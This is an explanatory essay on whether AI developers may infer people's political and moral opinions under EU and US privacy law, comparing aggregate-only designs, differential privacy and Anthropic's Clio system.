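Processing personal data in the EU requires a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. One such basis is legitimate interest, which applies when an organization needs the data for a lawful aim and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that aim. AI companies often rely on it to train their models. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* notes that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, set out conditions for doing so in December 2024.

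Wanting a chatbot's policy to reflect what people think is probably a legitimate interest. If the developer were predicting Ana's taste in soup, that interest might be enough. But special category data also needs an exception under Article 9, and legitimate interest isn't one. A developer therefore can't escape Article 9's ban by showing that its predictions do more good than harm. The ban would still apply even though some of the 480 statements have nothing to do with politics. In the Meta case, the CJEU said that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set.

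*Model Driven Engineering for Data Protection and Privacy* (2020) lists the exceptions, most of which concern matters such as medicine, employment and legal claims. One lets non-profit bodies with a political, philosophical or religious aim process data about their own members, which might help a right-to-die association but not an AI company. The exceptions left for the developer are consent, data people have made public, research and statistics, and substantial public interest.

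### Asking Ana for explicit consent

Consent must always be informed, specific, freely given and unambiguous, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. For special category data it must also be explicit. According to *Automating privacy decisions* (2023), the EDPB takes this to mean an "express statement of consent". The developer could show Ana the full list of statements and ask her to confirm a sentence such as "You may predict my answers to the statements I haven't seen, and use the predictions to help decide how the chatbot behaves." A clause about "improving our services" in the terms of use wouldn't be enough.

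To keep the choice free, the developer should let people answer their 20 questions and collect the same payment without agreeing to any predictions. It would also have to leave those who refuse out of the model's training, because a latent factor model can't learn from people's votes without assigning each of them numbers. Refusals could bring back some of the bias that inference was meant to remove. For example, if 15 of the 50 participants with serious disabilities refuse because they distrust the project, and those 15 are more opposed to assisted dying than the other 35, the estimate will overstate the group's support for it.

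Ana could also withdraw her consent, which the GDPR requires to be as easy as giving it. The developer would then have to delete her two numbers and its guesses about her opinions, but its earlier use of them would remain lawful. It could probably keep the statements' numbers, since her 20 votes were only 0.1% of the votes used to calculate them.

Consent is harder to arrange for the reading app, which would have to ask all 950,000 users who never posted a view, and for a chatbot that picks up clues during a conversation. Even for the survey, consent may not be enough in every country. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that member states may abolish the consent exception for special category data, so the developer would need to check each country's law.

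### Opinions that people have made public

The ban doesn't apply to data that a person has "manifestly" made public, and the usual example is a political opinion that a politician has announced. If a member of parliament has campaigned for advance consent, the developer can record that, but it can't so easily record a prediction that the politician would oppose a 90-day waiting period, because they haven't published any view on the subject.

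The CJEU reads this exception narrowly. In the Meta case it said that people don't make anything public just by visiting a website. Pressing a "Like" button counts only if they have knowingly chosen settings that let an unlimited number of people see that they pressed it. In 2024 the Court ruled on a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who had mentioned at a public panel discussion that he is gay. It held that his statement didn't allow Meta to collect other data about his sexual orientation from outside its platform and analyze them to personalize his advertisements.

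If Ana wrote publicly that doctors should be free to refuse, the developer could probably store that post. But it would be hard to argue that she had also published her opinion on dementia. The law here is close to Rumbold and Wilson's view that people keep their right to privacy over facts they didn't know others could infer.

The exception does suit Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's idea of using the public positions of politicians and parties to keep political information out of a recommender.

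### Research, statistics and the public interest

Article 9(2)(j) allows processing for scientific research and statistics, but only where EU or national law authorizes it and protects the people concerned. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, for example, lets an organization process special category data without consent if research or statistics require it and the organization's interests significantly outweigh those of the person concerned. The organization must anonymize the data as soon as the purpose allows.

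A company can do scientific research and profit from the results. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of EU governments' negotiating position, would confirm both points in the GDPR's explanatory text. It would have organizations justify calling their work research case by case, considering its objective characteristics. A study that compares ways of filling in a sparse table of votes, with a published method and a test on hidden votes, would have a good claim to be research. Running the same software every month to update a commercial chatbot looks more like product development.

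Article 89 also requires researchers to avoid identifying people if they can reach their goal without doing so. STUMP needs Ana's votes but not her email address, so the developer should remove the addresses before it trains the model, and delete the rows once it has its estimates. It would also have to explain why it needed predictions when it could have recruited more disabled participants. Tailoring a chatbot's answers to Ana wouldn't qualify as either research or statistics, since the rules on statistics exclude using the results for decisions about particular people.

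The exception for substantial public interest in Article 9(2)(g) also requires a basis in law, so a developer can't invoke it just by calling its project democratic. According to the GDPR's explanatory text, political parties may sometimes need to compile data on people's political opinions for elections. Spain passed a law in 2018 allowing its parties to do this, but the Constitutional Court struck the provision down in 2019 because parliament had specified neither the public interest nor adequate safeguards. A parliament could presumably pass a better law for a national consultation on AI, but until one does, the developer of the assisted dying survey can't rely on this exception.

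EU law allows some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI systems. That might help a developer check whether its chatbot treats religious users worse than others, but it probably wouldn't cover inferring what those users think about dementia and consent.

### Whether X needs its raters' consent

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti consider Community Notes unlawful in the EU unless contributors consent. If the rater factors reveal political opinions, X needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, and consent is the obvious one.

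X could reply that it measures disagreement, not politics. This argument is stronger in Japan and Brazil, where the factor partly reflects attitudes towards elites and institutions, than in countries where it separates left from right. But X's aim wouldn't matter under the Meta judgment, and X has had fair warning, because researchers have published evidence of what the factor means.

X publishes the ratings with code numbers instead of account names. In a 2025 case about comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, the CJEU held that coded data aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind the codes. The ruling may protect researchers who download the ratings, but it doesn't help X, which can match the codes to accounts.

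Another possible defense comes from the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms in the EU to reduce risks to elections and public debate. X could argue that bridging serves a substantial public interest recognized in that law. But the act doesn't require platforms to estimate their users' politics, and it sets no specific safeguards for doing so. The act therefore seems unlikely to satisfy a court that wants as much detail as the Spanish judges did.

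Contributors volunteer and can read the formula, but that isn't explicit consent either. It does suggest that X could get consent fairly easily, by adding a clear statement to the sign-up page and asking existing contributors when they next rate a note. Anyone who refused would lose only an unpaid role. Refusals would mainly harm Community Notes in languages such as Greek, which already have too few raters. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's conclusion is probably right, but fixing the problem needn't mean ending Community Notes.

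*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that X's software can also label posts by political inclination. When X turns on a layer run by its language model Grok, the software attaches 13 annotations to every post it ranks, including a political label with values such as left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is "used only for metrics tracking", and the auditors found no filter or ranking step that used it. They still think it comes close to processing special category data. X could answer that someone who posts "Vote Green" has made the opinion public, but it would have more trouble defending a "right" label on a post about trucks. The code can also count the labeled posts each viewer sees, which allows inferences about people who have posted nothing.

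### The Digital Omnibus

A draft European Commission proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws, leaked in November 2025, would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly" reveals a trait. Ana's stated answers would have kept their special protection, but most of the 480 guesses about her would probably have lost it. The name of a Lithuanian official's husband would probably have lost it too, since readers have to deduce the official's sexual orientation from the name.

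The Commission dropped this idea from the Digital Omnibus, the proposal it published later that month. It kept a narrower definition of personal data, under which the same record could be personal data for one organization but not for another that couldn't identify the person. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. The Commission also proposed a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data left over in AI datasets and models.

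The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where member state governments negotiate. Governments opposed the new definition from February 2026 onward, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor also opposed it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the Council's first compromise text for leaving the definition out. Latvia objected to the exception for AI datasets, arguing that the GDPR is supposed to treat all technologies alike.

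In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that governments had rejected Article 88c, the provision on legitimate interest. By September it was back as Article 88bis in a leaked text from Ireland, which was chairing the Council. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's federation of teachers' unions, urged governments to reject it.

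On 21 October 2026 the Council adopted its position, which keeps the definition of personal data and includes Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the position tolerates sensitive data in AI datasets only as an incidental residue. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany's reported complaints were about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote is weak evidence of its view of AI training.

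Ireland's Europe minister, Thomas Byrne, defended the package as a way to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" while keeping the law's existing goals. Supporters can add that companies already train AI on the basis of legitimate interest, and that a clear rule would end years of argument over whether this is lawful.

noyb, the campaign group founded by Schrems, takes a very different view. Its *AI* (2026) calls the change a "digital expropriation" that would make nearly any use of personal data lawful in the context of AI. The group says the change would affect people who were never customers of an AI company, and would cover posts they wrote decades ago. It adds that the safeguards in Article 88bis mostly repeat existing duties.

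noyb has a good point about the safeguards, but its claim that AI processing would become lawful automatically is more doubtful. By Cornelißen's reading, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, and those people could still object. In practice few people would, because they would first have to find out that a company had their data.

Others think the Council has been too timid. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (June 2026) complained that governments were trimming the proposed law and leaving more for regulators to interpret, when regulators' strict readings had made reform necessary.

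Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says largely preserves existing safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions. The full Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can't start negotiating with the Council until it does. The GDPR applies as it stands until the two agree on a text.

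### Could a deliberate guess be incidental?

None of this would help the developer of the assisted dying survey much, even if the Council got everything it wanted. The June draft of its position explains what "incidental and residual" means. The organization must not have intended to process the sensitive data, must not need them for its purpose, and must have tried to keep them out, for example by filtering. Data that people provide to an AI system while using it don't count either. Applied to the examples discussed so far, these conditions would give roughly the following results:

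| Data | Did the organization intend to process it? | Would the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's forum post naming their party, in a language model's training text | No, if it tried to filter out such posts | Probably |
| A message in which Ana tells a chatbot how she votes | Perhaps not | No, because she provided it during use |
| The left-right direction in X's recommender | Apparently not | Doubtful, since X would have to act once it knew |
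| The rater factors in Community Notes | X wanted to separate viewpoints, political or not | Probably not |
| The 480 guesses in Ana's row | Yes | No |

The developer needs the guesses for its purpose, because its method can't produce totals without them. This is true even if it argues that it only wants the totals and that the guesses are a by-product. Under the draft, organizations that need such data for their purpose must rely on the existing exceptions, starting with explicit consent. The guesses also aren't leftover data, because the model creates them.

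The recommender is a closer case, since X may never have wanted to know anyone's politics. If the exception applied, X would have to remove any political information it identified, or at least stop the system from using it to produce recommendations. If X had to estimate users' politics to find that information, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did, it might need an Article 9 exception to comply.

The developer couldn't avoid the ban by having a contractor make the predictions, either. Under the Council's position, coded data aren't personal data for an outside recipient who can't identify anyone, but contractors working on a company's behalf would still be subject to the GDPR. The predictions would in any case become personal data again when the developer matched them to Ana's email address.

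### Faces and text under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the only outright ban on inferring people's political opinions. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has prohibited systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to deduce their political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, race, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Consent doesn't lift the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

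An employer would break this rule if it ran software like Kosinski's on photographs of its staff to find out who was conservative. Kosinski's own study would have been less likely to break it, because the act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioral characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Ana's votes and posts record what she chose to say, so predictions from them fall outside the ban. The Commission's guidelines on the act make the same distinction for software that detects emotions, counting analysis of a person's typing rhythm as biometric but not analysis of what they write.

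One reason for treating faces more strictly is that people can't easily hide them. But people can't easily keep their politics from showing in years of ordinary posts either, and language models have predicted people's political party from such posts at least as well as Kosinski's software did from photographs, although the tests aren't directly comparable. People in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR for protection against guesses from text.

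### Inferred opinions in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. California's privacy law comes closest in its treatment of inferences, because its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, beliefs or behavior. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see inferences that a business generated itself, even from public sources, though the business needn't reveal its algorithm. If the survey's developer were large enough for the law to apply, a Californian participant could probably demand to see the row of data about her.

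She would have less power to stop the developer from making the prediction. California's list of sensitive information includes religious and philosophical beliefs but not political opinions, so a prediction of her party wouldn't count, though one about assisted dying might count as a philosophical belief. Even for sensitive information, she could only limit how the business uses it, and that right doesn't apply if the business isn't trying to infer anything about her. In the Meta case, by contrast, the CJEU held that EU protection for sensitive data applies whether or not the company intended to obtain such data.

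Many other states require consent before a company processes sensitive data, but their lists of sensitive data also generally leave out political opinion. Colorado's rules explicitly cover inferences about religion, health, sexual orientation, ethnicity and citizenship, and normally require consent for them. A company doesn't need consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person, it doesn't share the inferences or use them for anything else, and it deletes them within 24 hours. This is close to the idea of calculating Ana's row and deleting it the same afternoon, for which European law makes no exception.

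American data companies openly sell election campaigns a score for each voter that estimates which party the person supports. Österreichische Post had to pay €13 million after selling very similar estimates.

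## Do systems that keep only group totals avoid the harm?

The developer of the assisted dying survey wants to know what 1,000 people think, rather than Ana's opinion in particular. It could therefore try to avoid the ethical and legal objections with an aggregate-only design, a system meant to output or keep only totals or patterns for groups, never a prediction about a named person. In most such designs, a computer still predicts Ana's opinion at some point. It matters whose computer that is, how long it keeps the prediction, and what someone could learn about her from the totals.

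### Where a guess about Ana would exist

The most obvious method is to predict every missing answer, add up each column of the table and delete the guesses the same day. Until the guesses are deleted, the developer's staff could read Ana's row, a hacker could copy it, or a court could order the developer to hand it over.

Deleting the 480 guesses also achieves little by itself. The model calculated them from Ana's two numbers, −1.5 and 0.4, so anyone who has those and the statements' numbers can recalculate the guesses almost instantly. If the developer deletes her two numbers but keeps her 20 votes, it can work out the two numbers again. To get rid of the guesses for good, the developer has to delete the votes too, and then it can't use them to check its results.

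The developer could instead have each participant's phone make the predictions. The developer would send the statements' numbers to Ana's phone, which would combine them with her votes to predict her other answers. The phones would then disguise their predictions before sending them, so that only the total is revealed. Suppose three phones predict answers to the statement about dementia and advance consent, with 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree". Each pair of phones shares a secret random number, which one phone adds to its prediction and the other subtracts.

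| Phone | Prediction | Shared with Ana | Shared with Luca | Shared with Mei | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 0 | | +52 | +17 | 69 |
| Luca's | 1 | −52 | | +30 | −21 |
| Mei's | 1 | −17 | −30 | | −46 |
| Total | 2 | | | | 2 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the developer learns that two of the three would agree but not which two. Real systems use far larger random numbers, so a figure such as 69 reveals nothing.

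With this method, unlike the server version, the app could show Ana her predicted answers and let her correct them before they count, without the developer ever holding a list of guesses under her name. But the developer still needs people's votes to calculate the statements' numbers, and has to either collect those votes centrally or train the model across the phones.

The developer could also add random noise to the totals before publishing them. This protects only the published totals, so it can be combined with the other methods and doesn't affect where the guesses are made. Finally, the developer could estimate each group's opinion directly, without predicting anyone's answers.

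| Design | Does a guess about Ana exist? | Who could see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, add up, delete | Yes, until the developer deletes everything it could recalculate it from | The developer's staff and anyone who gets into its server |
| Predict on phones, combine in disguise | Yes, on her phone | Ana and anyone who gets into her phone |
| Publish totals with noise | Yes | Depends on where the developer makes the predictions |
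| Estimate groups directly | No | Nobody |

### How two totals can give one person away

Suppose the developer announces that 640 of the 1,000 participants would agree that "Every patient who asks should first have to see a hospice doctor". Ana then withdraws her consent and mentions this to a colleague. The developer removes her without retraining the model and updates the total on its website to 639 out of 999. The colleague can subtract the new total from the old one and conclude that the model had predicted Ana would agree. If it had predicted that she would disagree, the total would still be 640.

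Ana exposed the prediction by using her right to withdraw, even though the developer published only totals and may have deleted every row. Making the predictions on people's phones wouldn't have prevented this, because the disguise hides each person's contribution but leaves the total exact.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from Europe's data protection regulators, include a similar example about pay. A company publishes that its engineers earn a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them form a team costing €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

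Many organizations refuse to publish totals for very small groups, but a minimum size wouldn't have protected Ana, because both groups had about 1,000 members. A minimum also doesn't help when everyone in a group gives the same answer. In another of the EDPB's examples, a manager sees how many team members chose each score from 1 to 5 when asked whether the company encourages people to learn from mistakes. If the whole team replied and nobody chose a score above 3, the manager knows that each of them is critical.

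Predicted answers can make unanimity look more common than it is. Suppose eight participants each have an 80% chance of opposing advance consent. If the developer rounds each prediction to a "no", it will report that all eight are opposed. If their opinions were independent, the chance of that would be only 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Adding the probabilities instead gives an expected 6.4 opponents, which is a better estimate and doesn't attribute a definite opinion to anyone.

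### What noise protects and what it costs

Differential privacy addresses this kind of subtraction by limiting how much one person's data can change what a system publishes. For a simple count, the developer can add random noise from the Laplace distribution to the total. The probability of drawing a number near *x* is proportional to *e*^(−ε|*x*|), so large errors are rare. With an ε of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/0.5, or about 2.8, and roughly 78% of published totals fall within three of the true total.

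In the worst case, an observer knows the other 999 predictions and wants to know Ana's. The others add up to 639, and the developer publishes 641. If the model predicted that Ana would agree, the true total is 640 and the noise was +1. If it predicted that she would disagree, the true total is 639 and the noise was +2. The first explanation is *e*^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as the second, and no published figure could make this ratio larger.

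For two releases, the limits multiply to *e*^1, or 2.72. If both totals include Ana, an observer who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely can therefore become at most 2.72/3.72, or about 73%, sure. If she leaves before the second release, only the first total contains her prediction, and the limit falls to 1.65/2.65, or 62%. Subtracting the totals is now almost useless, because the result has a standard deviation of 4 and the colleague is looking for a difference of 1.

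The noise hardly affects the overall finding, since 2.8 people out of 1,000 is less than a third of a percentage point. It distorts the result for a small group much more. Suppose eight participants depend on a ventilator, and the model predicts that five of them would agree with the hospice statement. The standard deviation is still 2.8 people, which is now 35 percentage points. The noisy count has a 30% chance of falling below four, which would make a majority look like a minority, and about a 4% chance of being negative.

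This is awkward for supporters of inference, who most want to fill in missing votes for small groups. The conflict is less severe for groups of moderate size. For the 50 participants with serious disabilities, the noise has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Even with the best method on that measure, Lequeu and colleagues found an average gap of 21.7 points for the worst-predicted group, so at that size the model's mistakes are probably a bigger problem than the noise.

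Each published total also adds to the privacy loss. If the developer published one for each of its 500 statements with an ε of 0.5, the combined ε would be 250, which guarantees practically no privacy. Dividing an ε of 0.5 equally among all 500 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1,400, more than the number of participants. More refined ways of adding up the losses need less noise, but publishing only the totals that the developer uses would be simpler. If it published five totals with an ε of 0.1 each, the noise in each would have a standard deviation of 14 people, or 1.4 percentage points.

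### When one person's votes change other people's predictions

These calculations assume that removing Ana changes the total by at most one, which is true of a count of real votes but may not be of a count of predictions. In STUMP, everyone's votes help set *W*, the shared part of the model that turns a statement's wording into numbers. If the developer trains the model without Ana's votes, the hospice statement's numbers will change slightly, and so will everyone's predicted chance of agreeing with it.

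Suppose six people had a predicted chance of just over 50%, and retraining without Ana lowers it to just under 50%. If the developer counts each prediction as a yes or a no, the total falls by seven (Ana and these six), from 640 to 633. Noise designed for a change of one then allows a likelihood ratio of *e*^(0.5 × 7), or about 33. Someone who thought it equally likely that Ana had or hadn't taken part could become 97% sure. The developer may advertise an ε of 0.5, but the real figure here is 3.5, and it could be higher for somebody with more unusual votes.

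Adding up probabilities instead of rounding each one to yes or no would avoid sudden jumps, but it wouldn't solve the problem. If 999 people's predictions each rose by half a percentage point, the total would still rise by about five. The risk may be greater in a system like the one Ding and colleagues built, where a few members' replies shape the predictions about everyone else in the group.

The developer could fix this by also adding noise during training and counting the privacy loss from training towards the total ε. Or it could calculate the statements' numbers from an earlier survey of other people, so that Ana's votes affect only her own row, though the people surveyed would then need protection too. A claim that "the totals are differentially private" means little until the developer explains how it trained the model.

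### What no amount of noise removes

Ana's colleague Ben, who is over 55 and goes to church every week, refused to take part. Suppose 200 participants also fit that description, and the model predicts that 150 of them oppose advance consent. If the developer adds noise to that count, it might publish 147 or 153, which is 73.5% or 76.5% of the group. Ben's employer would conclude from either figure that he is probably opposed.

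Noise could protect Ben only if there were enough of it to make the finding useless. With an ε of 0.01, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 141 people in a group of 200, so the employer and everyone else would learn almost nothing from the result.

The hospice statement shows how little of the information about a person needs to come from that person. Someone with no idea what Ana thought would put the chance that she agrees at 50%. After learning that 64% of participants would agree, they would raise it to 64%. That is a slightly larger change than a single noisy total could produce for the observer who already knew everybody else's prediction.

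Ben also has a complaint that he wouldn't have about an ordinary poll, because the count of 150 opponents is mostly based on guesses about people's opinions. If only 110 of the 200 are really opposed, the employer has applied a mistaken pattern to someone who never took part, and neither Ben nor the employer can detect the error from the published figure.

### Estimating a group without guessing about its members

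Pollsters have long estimated what groups think without predicting each member's opinion. For example, a pollster can weight survey answers by age and estimate that 40% of a group think a 90-day waiting period is too long, without predicting Ana's answer.

But the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, mostly because only 10 of the 40 people who judged that statement were 35 or older. Weighting helps even less with the participants who have serious disabilities, since only about two of them judged each statement, and two answers can only produce an estimate of 0%, 50% or 100%.

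Pollsters can do better with multilevel regression and poststratification. They use a survey to model how likely each type of person is to agree, for example churchgoing women over 55 who work in health care. For types with few respondents, the model also uses answers from similar types. The pollsters then multiply each estimate by the number of people of that type. Each estimate is a prediction about a type of person, and nobody has to attach it to Ana. Österreichische Post's party affinities began similarly, as estimates for marketing groups, and became a legal problem when the company assigned them to named people.

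Weighting requires the developer to collect demographic details such as age and occupation. The EDPB suggests that opinion survey answers without these details may be impossible to match to a person. A latent factor model can work without them, so a developer that replaces it with weighting may make people's stated answers easier to trace back to them.

Language models can be used to estimate a group's opinion without surveying it. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave a model only the demographic makeup of part of the American population and had it generate survey answers. The overall distributions could be very similar to real ones, but how well they matched varied with the group and the topic, which Sun and colleagues attributed to social biases in the models.

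Models may also contain more information about public opinion than their answers show. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang examined the internal activity of language models for 22 demographic groups and a wide range of topics. Estimates taken from this activity matched the distribution of people's real answers 52–66% better than the models' own outputs did. They were about as good as estimates from models retrained for the task, and needed nearly 300 times less computation. The information about opinions appeared in the middle layers, and the researchers traced its loss to the final step, in which a model turns its internal activity into words.

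These percentages measure improvement over the ordinary outputs, so they don't mean that the estimates were 52–66% accurate. Published polls also appear in the kind of text that models learn from, so a model might do worse on a new statement about dementia than on a question that pollsters have asked for decades. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, say that mixed results have left it unclear whether simulated opinions are reliable, and propose quality checks to run before relying on them.

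Jahanparast and colleagues also found internal features that respond to particular demographic groups, and could adjust them to move a model's answers closer to a group's opinions or further from them. A developer could use this to make a chatbot less biased towards the majority, and a political campaign could use it to write messages for one religious minority. Neither would need information about any individual member of the group. A developer could also announce what disabled people think about advance consent without having heard from any of them, which is hard to describe as wider representation.

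### Clio's patterns across conversations

Anthropic already uses a system called Clio to report patterns across conversations with its chatbot, Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). For each conversation, a language model answers a question, such as what task the user wanted help with, and leaves out private details. The software groups similar answers and discards any group that includes too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that contain private information. Clio therefore creates a record about each conversation, although analysts see only the groups.

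In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy. A check of its results for 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the summaries. Tamkin and colleagues count information about small groups as private, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. Differential privacy is hard to apply to written descriptions, so they combined several imperfect safeguards instead.

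These safeguards depend on what Anthropic is using Clio for. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a tool that never analyzes any specific individual's behavior. But when staff look for people who break Anthropic's rules, they turn off the minimum group size and the final check, and authorized staff can link the results to accounts. They used Clio this way on conversations about American politics and voting before the 2024 election, and most of the election-related activity they removed was campaigning that Anthropic prohibits. There may be good reasons for this, but users can't tell from the software's design whether it will keep only group patterns, so they have to trust the company's rules about when the safeguards apply.

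Clio could also attribute opinions to people who never expressed them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that three outside teams used it to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns the researchers about questions that force an answer. If Claude had to identify each user's attitude to running, it might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations disliked it, because reading is a sedentary hobby.

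A question about attitudes to assisted dying could go wrong in the same way if Claude counted a user who asked for a hospice's visiting hours as an opponent of the practice. Anthropic recommends allowing "n/a" as an answer, which would also be sensible for elicitation inference. Keeping only the totals makes such mistakes harder to find, because the researchers can't read the conversations behind a surprising result. Anthropic removed one question from the University of Oxford team's results after concluding that its wording had probably produced misleading descriptions.

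Researchers can sometimes work out a group that Clio has withheld. If Clio reports that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium frustration, the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organization. Nor does it count general findings about large populations, and it leaves group privacy concerns to the review of each study.

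Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, however, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered private medical facts in up to 65% of tests on invented conversations. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, they still succeeded in 2% of tests.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible on the real system but far too difficult to be worth the effort. That seems plausible for most users, though attacks could become easier. Annamalai and colleagues argue that only formal guarantees are enough, and point to URANIA, a similar system that provides them.

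### When a total is anonymous in European law

According to Recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory text, the regulation doesn't apply to anonymous information, including information used for statistics (ISW Legal, *GDPR Recitals*). A published total can therefore fall outside the law even though the law covers the work that produced it.

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, turning personal data into anonymous data is itself processing, so a developer that deletes its guesses about people's opinions a minute after adding them up still needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception. The EDPB counts immediate anonymization and deletion in an organization's favor when weighing its legitimate interests, but that doesn't lift the ban in Article 9.

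Having phones make the predictions wouldn't necessarily avoid the law either. The EDPB cites a CJEU judgment in which an organization that helped decide why and how to process personal data was jointly responsible for the processing, even without access to the data. The developer would decide what Ana's phone calculated and why, so it would probably be responsible too. The EDPB also distinguishes encryption, which is designed to be reversible, from anonymization. A developer could answer that the random numbers cancel out and nobody needs a key to recover the total, but it would have to show that it couldn't uncover Ana's prediction by cooperating with the owners of the other phones.

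The EDPB suggests a test, similar to differential privacy, to help decide whether a total is anonymous. It compares what someone could infer about a person from the published data with what they could infer from a version without that person's records. If the inference works equally well both ways, it comes from a general pattern, such as "green is a popular colour", which isn't personal data about Connor in the way that "Connor likes green" is. Similarly, if a bank uses anonymous loan records to predict that a new applicant won't repay, the prediction is personal data about the applicant, but the old records can remain anonymous.

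In the survey example, the test protects Ana and Ben differently. The exact totals of 640 and 639 reveal Ana's predicted answer only because one of them includes her, so together they would probably fail the test. The finding about churchgoers over 55 would pass for Ben, even if his employer uses it to guess his opinion. The law would hold the employer, not the developer, responsible for that guess.

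Noisy totals are harder to classify. The EDPB requires the risk of identification to be insignificant, not zero, but it doesn't say which ε is low enough. It would treat an attack as successful if the result was reliable enough for somebody to treat a person differently, even if the attack worked on only one person in the dataset. An employer might act on 73% confidence, so a developer whose system allowed that level of confidence couldn't be sure its totals would count as anonymous.

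Removing Ana's name from her votes wouldn't be enough to make the survey data anonymous. Hardly anyone else will have seen the same 20 of the 500 statements and answered them identically, so the EDPB would ask whether anyone could use that combination to single her out. The regulators also object to calling data anonymous while people are still identifiable. Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the consultation, and the details of the draft guidelines could still change.

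The developer might delete all the rows but keep the trained model. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting data about the people it was trained on and the risk of queries returning such data, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. A latent factor model that still contains Ana's two numbers under her name would clearly fail. A model that kept only the statements' numbers would probably pass, unless someone could use them to reconstruct an unusual participant's votes. The test concerns people whose data went into the model, so a model could pass and still be good at guessing what Ben thinks.

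Recital 162 also limits how statistics may be used. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Guidance on the Safeguards of Statistical Processing* (2018), statistical processing must produce aggregate data, and neither that data nor the personal data behind it may support decisions about a particular person. The developer could use its totals to write one policy for all users. But if the chatbot looked up the total for religious readers to decide what to tell Carla, it would no longer be using the data for statistics, even though it had consulted only a group figure.

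The Digital Omnibus may make some of this clearer. Cornelißen reports that the Council's position would oblige the EDPB to explain what anonymization requires in practice. The Commission's draft, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), would treat reusing personal data for statistics as compatible with an organization's original purpose for collecting it. That would help a company that already held people's votes for another reason, but the company would still need an Article 9 exception to predict the rest.

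### Which harms remain

A developer could combine these methods by predicting answers on people's phones, letting people correct them, and publishing a few noisy totals from a model trained with the same protection. This would nearly eliminate the risk that anyone learns what the model predicted for Ana. The model could still be wrong about disabled people as a group, and an employer could still apply the result to Ben.

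The table compares the designs on exposure of one person's opinion, misattribution of opinions, reuse for other purposes, targeting of groups, and unwanted representation, which means counting or speaking for people on questions they never answered.

| Design | Exposure | Misattribution | Reuse | Group targeting | Unwanted representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, add up, delete | Possible before deletion, and later from exact totals | Group errors remain, and are harder to check after deletion | Low for guesses if the votes go too, but the model may remain | Remains | Remains |
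| Predict on phones, combine in disguise | Possible through exact totals or access to the phone | People can correct their own guesses if the app shows them | Low for guesses, but the model remains | Remains | Lower if people can correct or withhold their guesses |
| Publish totals with noise | Strictly limited for published totals, if training has the same protection | Remains, and noise adds errors for small groups | Depends on what the developer keeps | Remains for large groups | Remains |
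| Weight survey answers | No guess to expose, but stated answers need protection | Low for large groups, unreliable for small ones | Possible for stated answers and demographic details | Remains | Limited, since some members of each group did answer |
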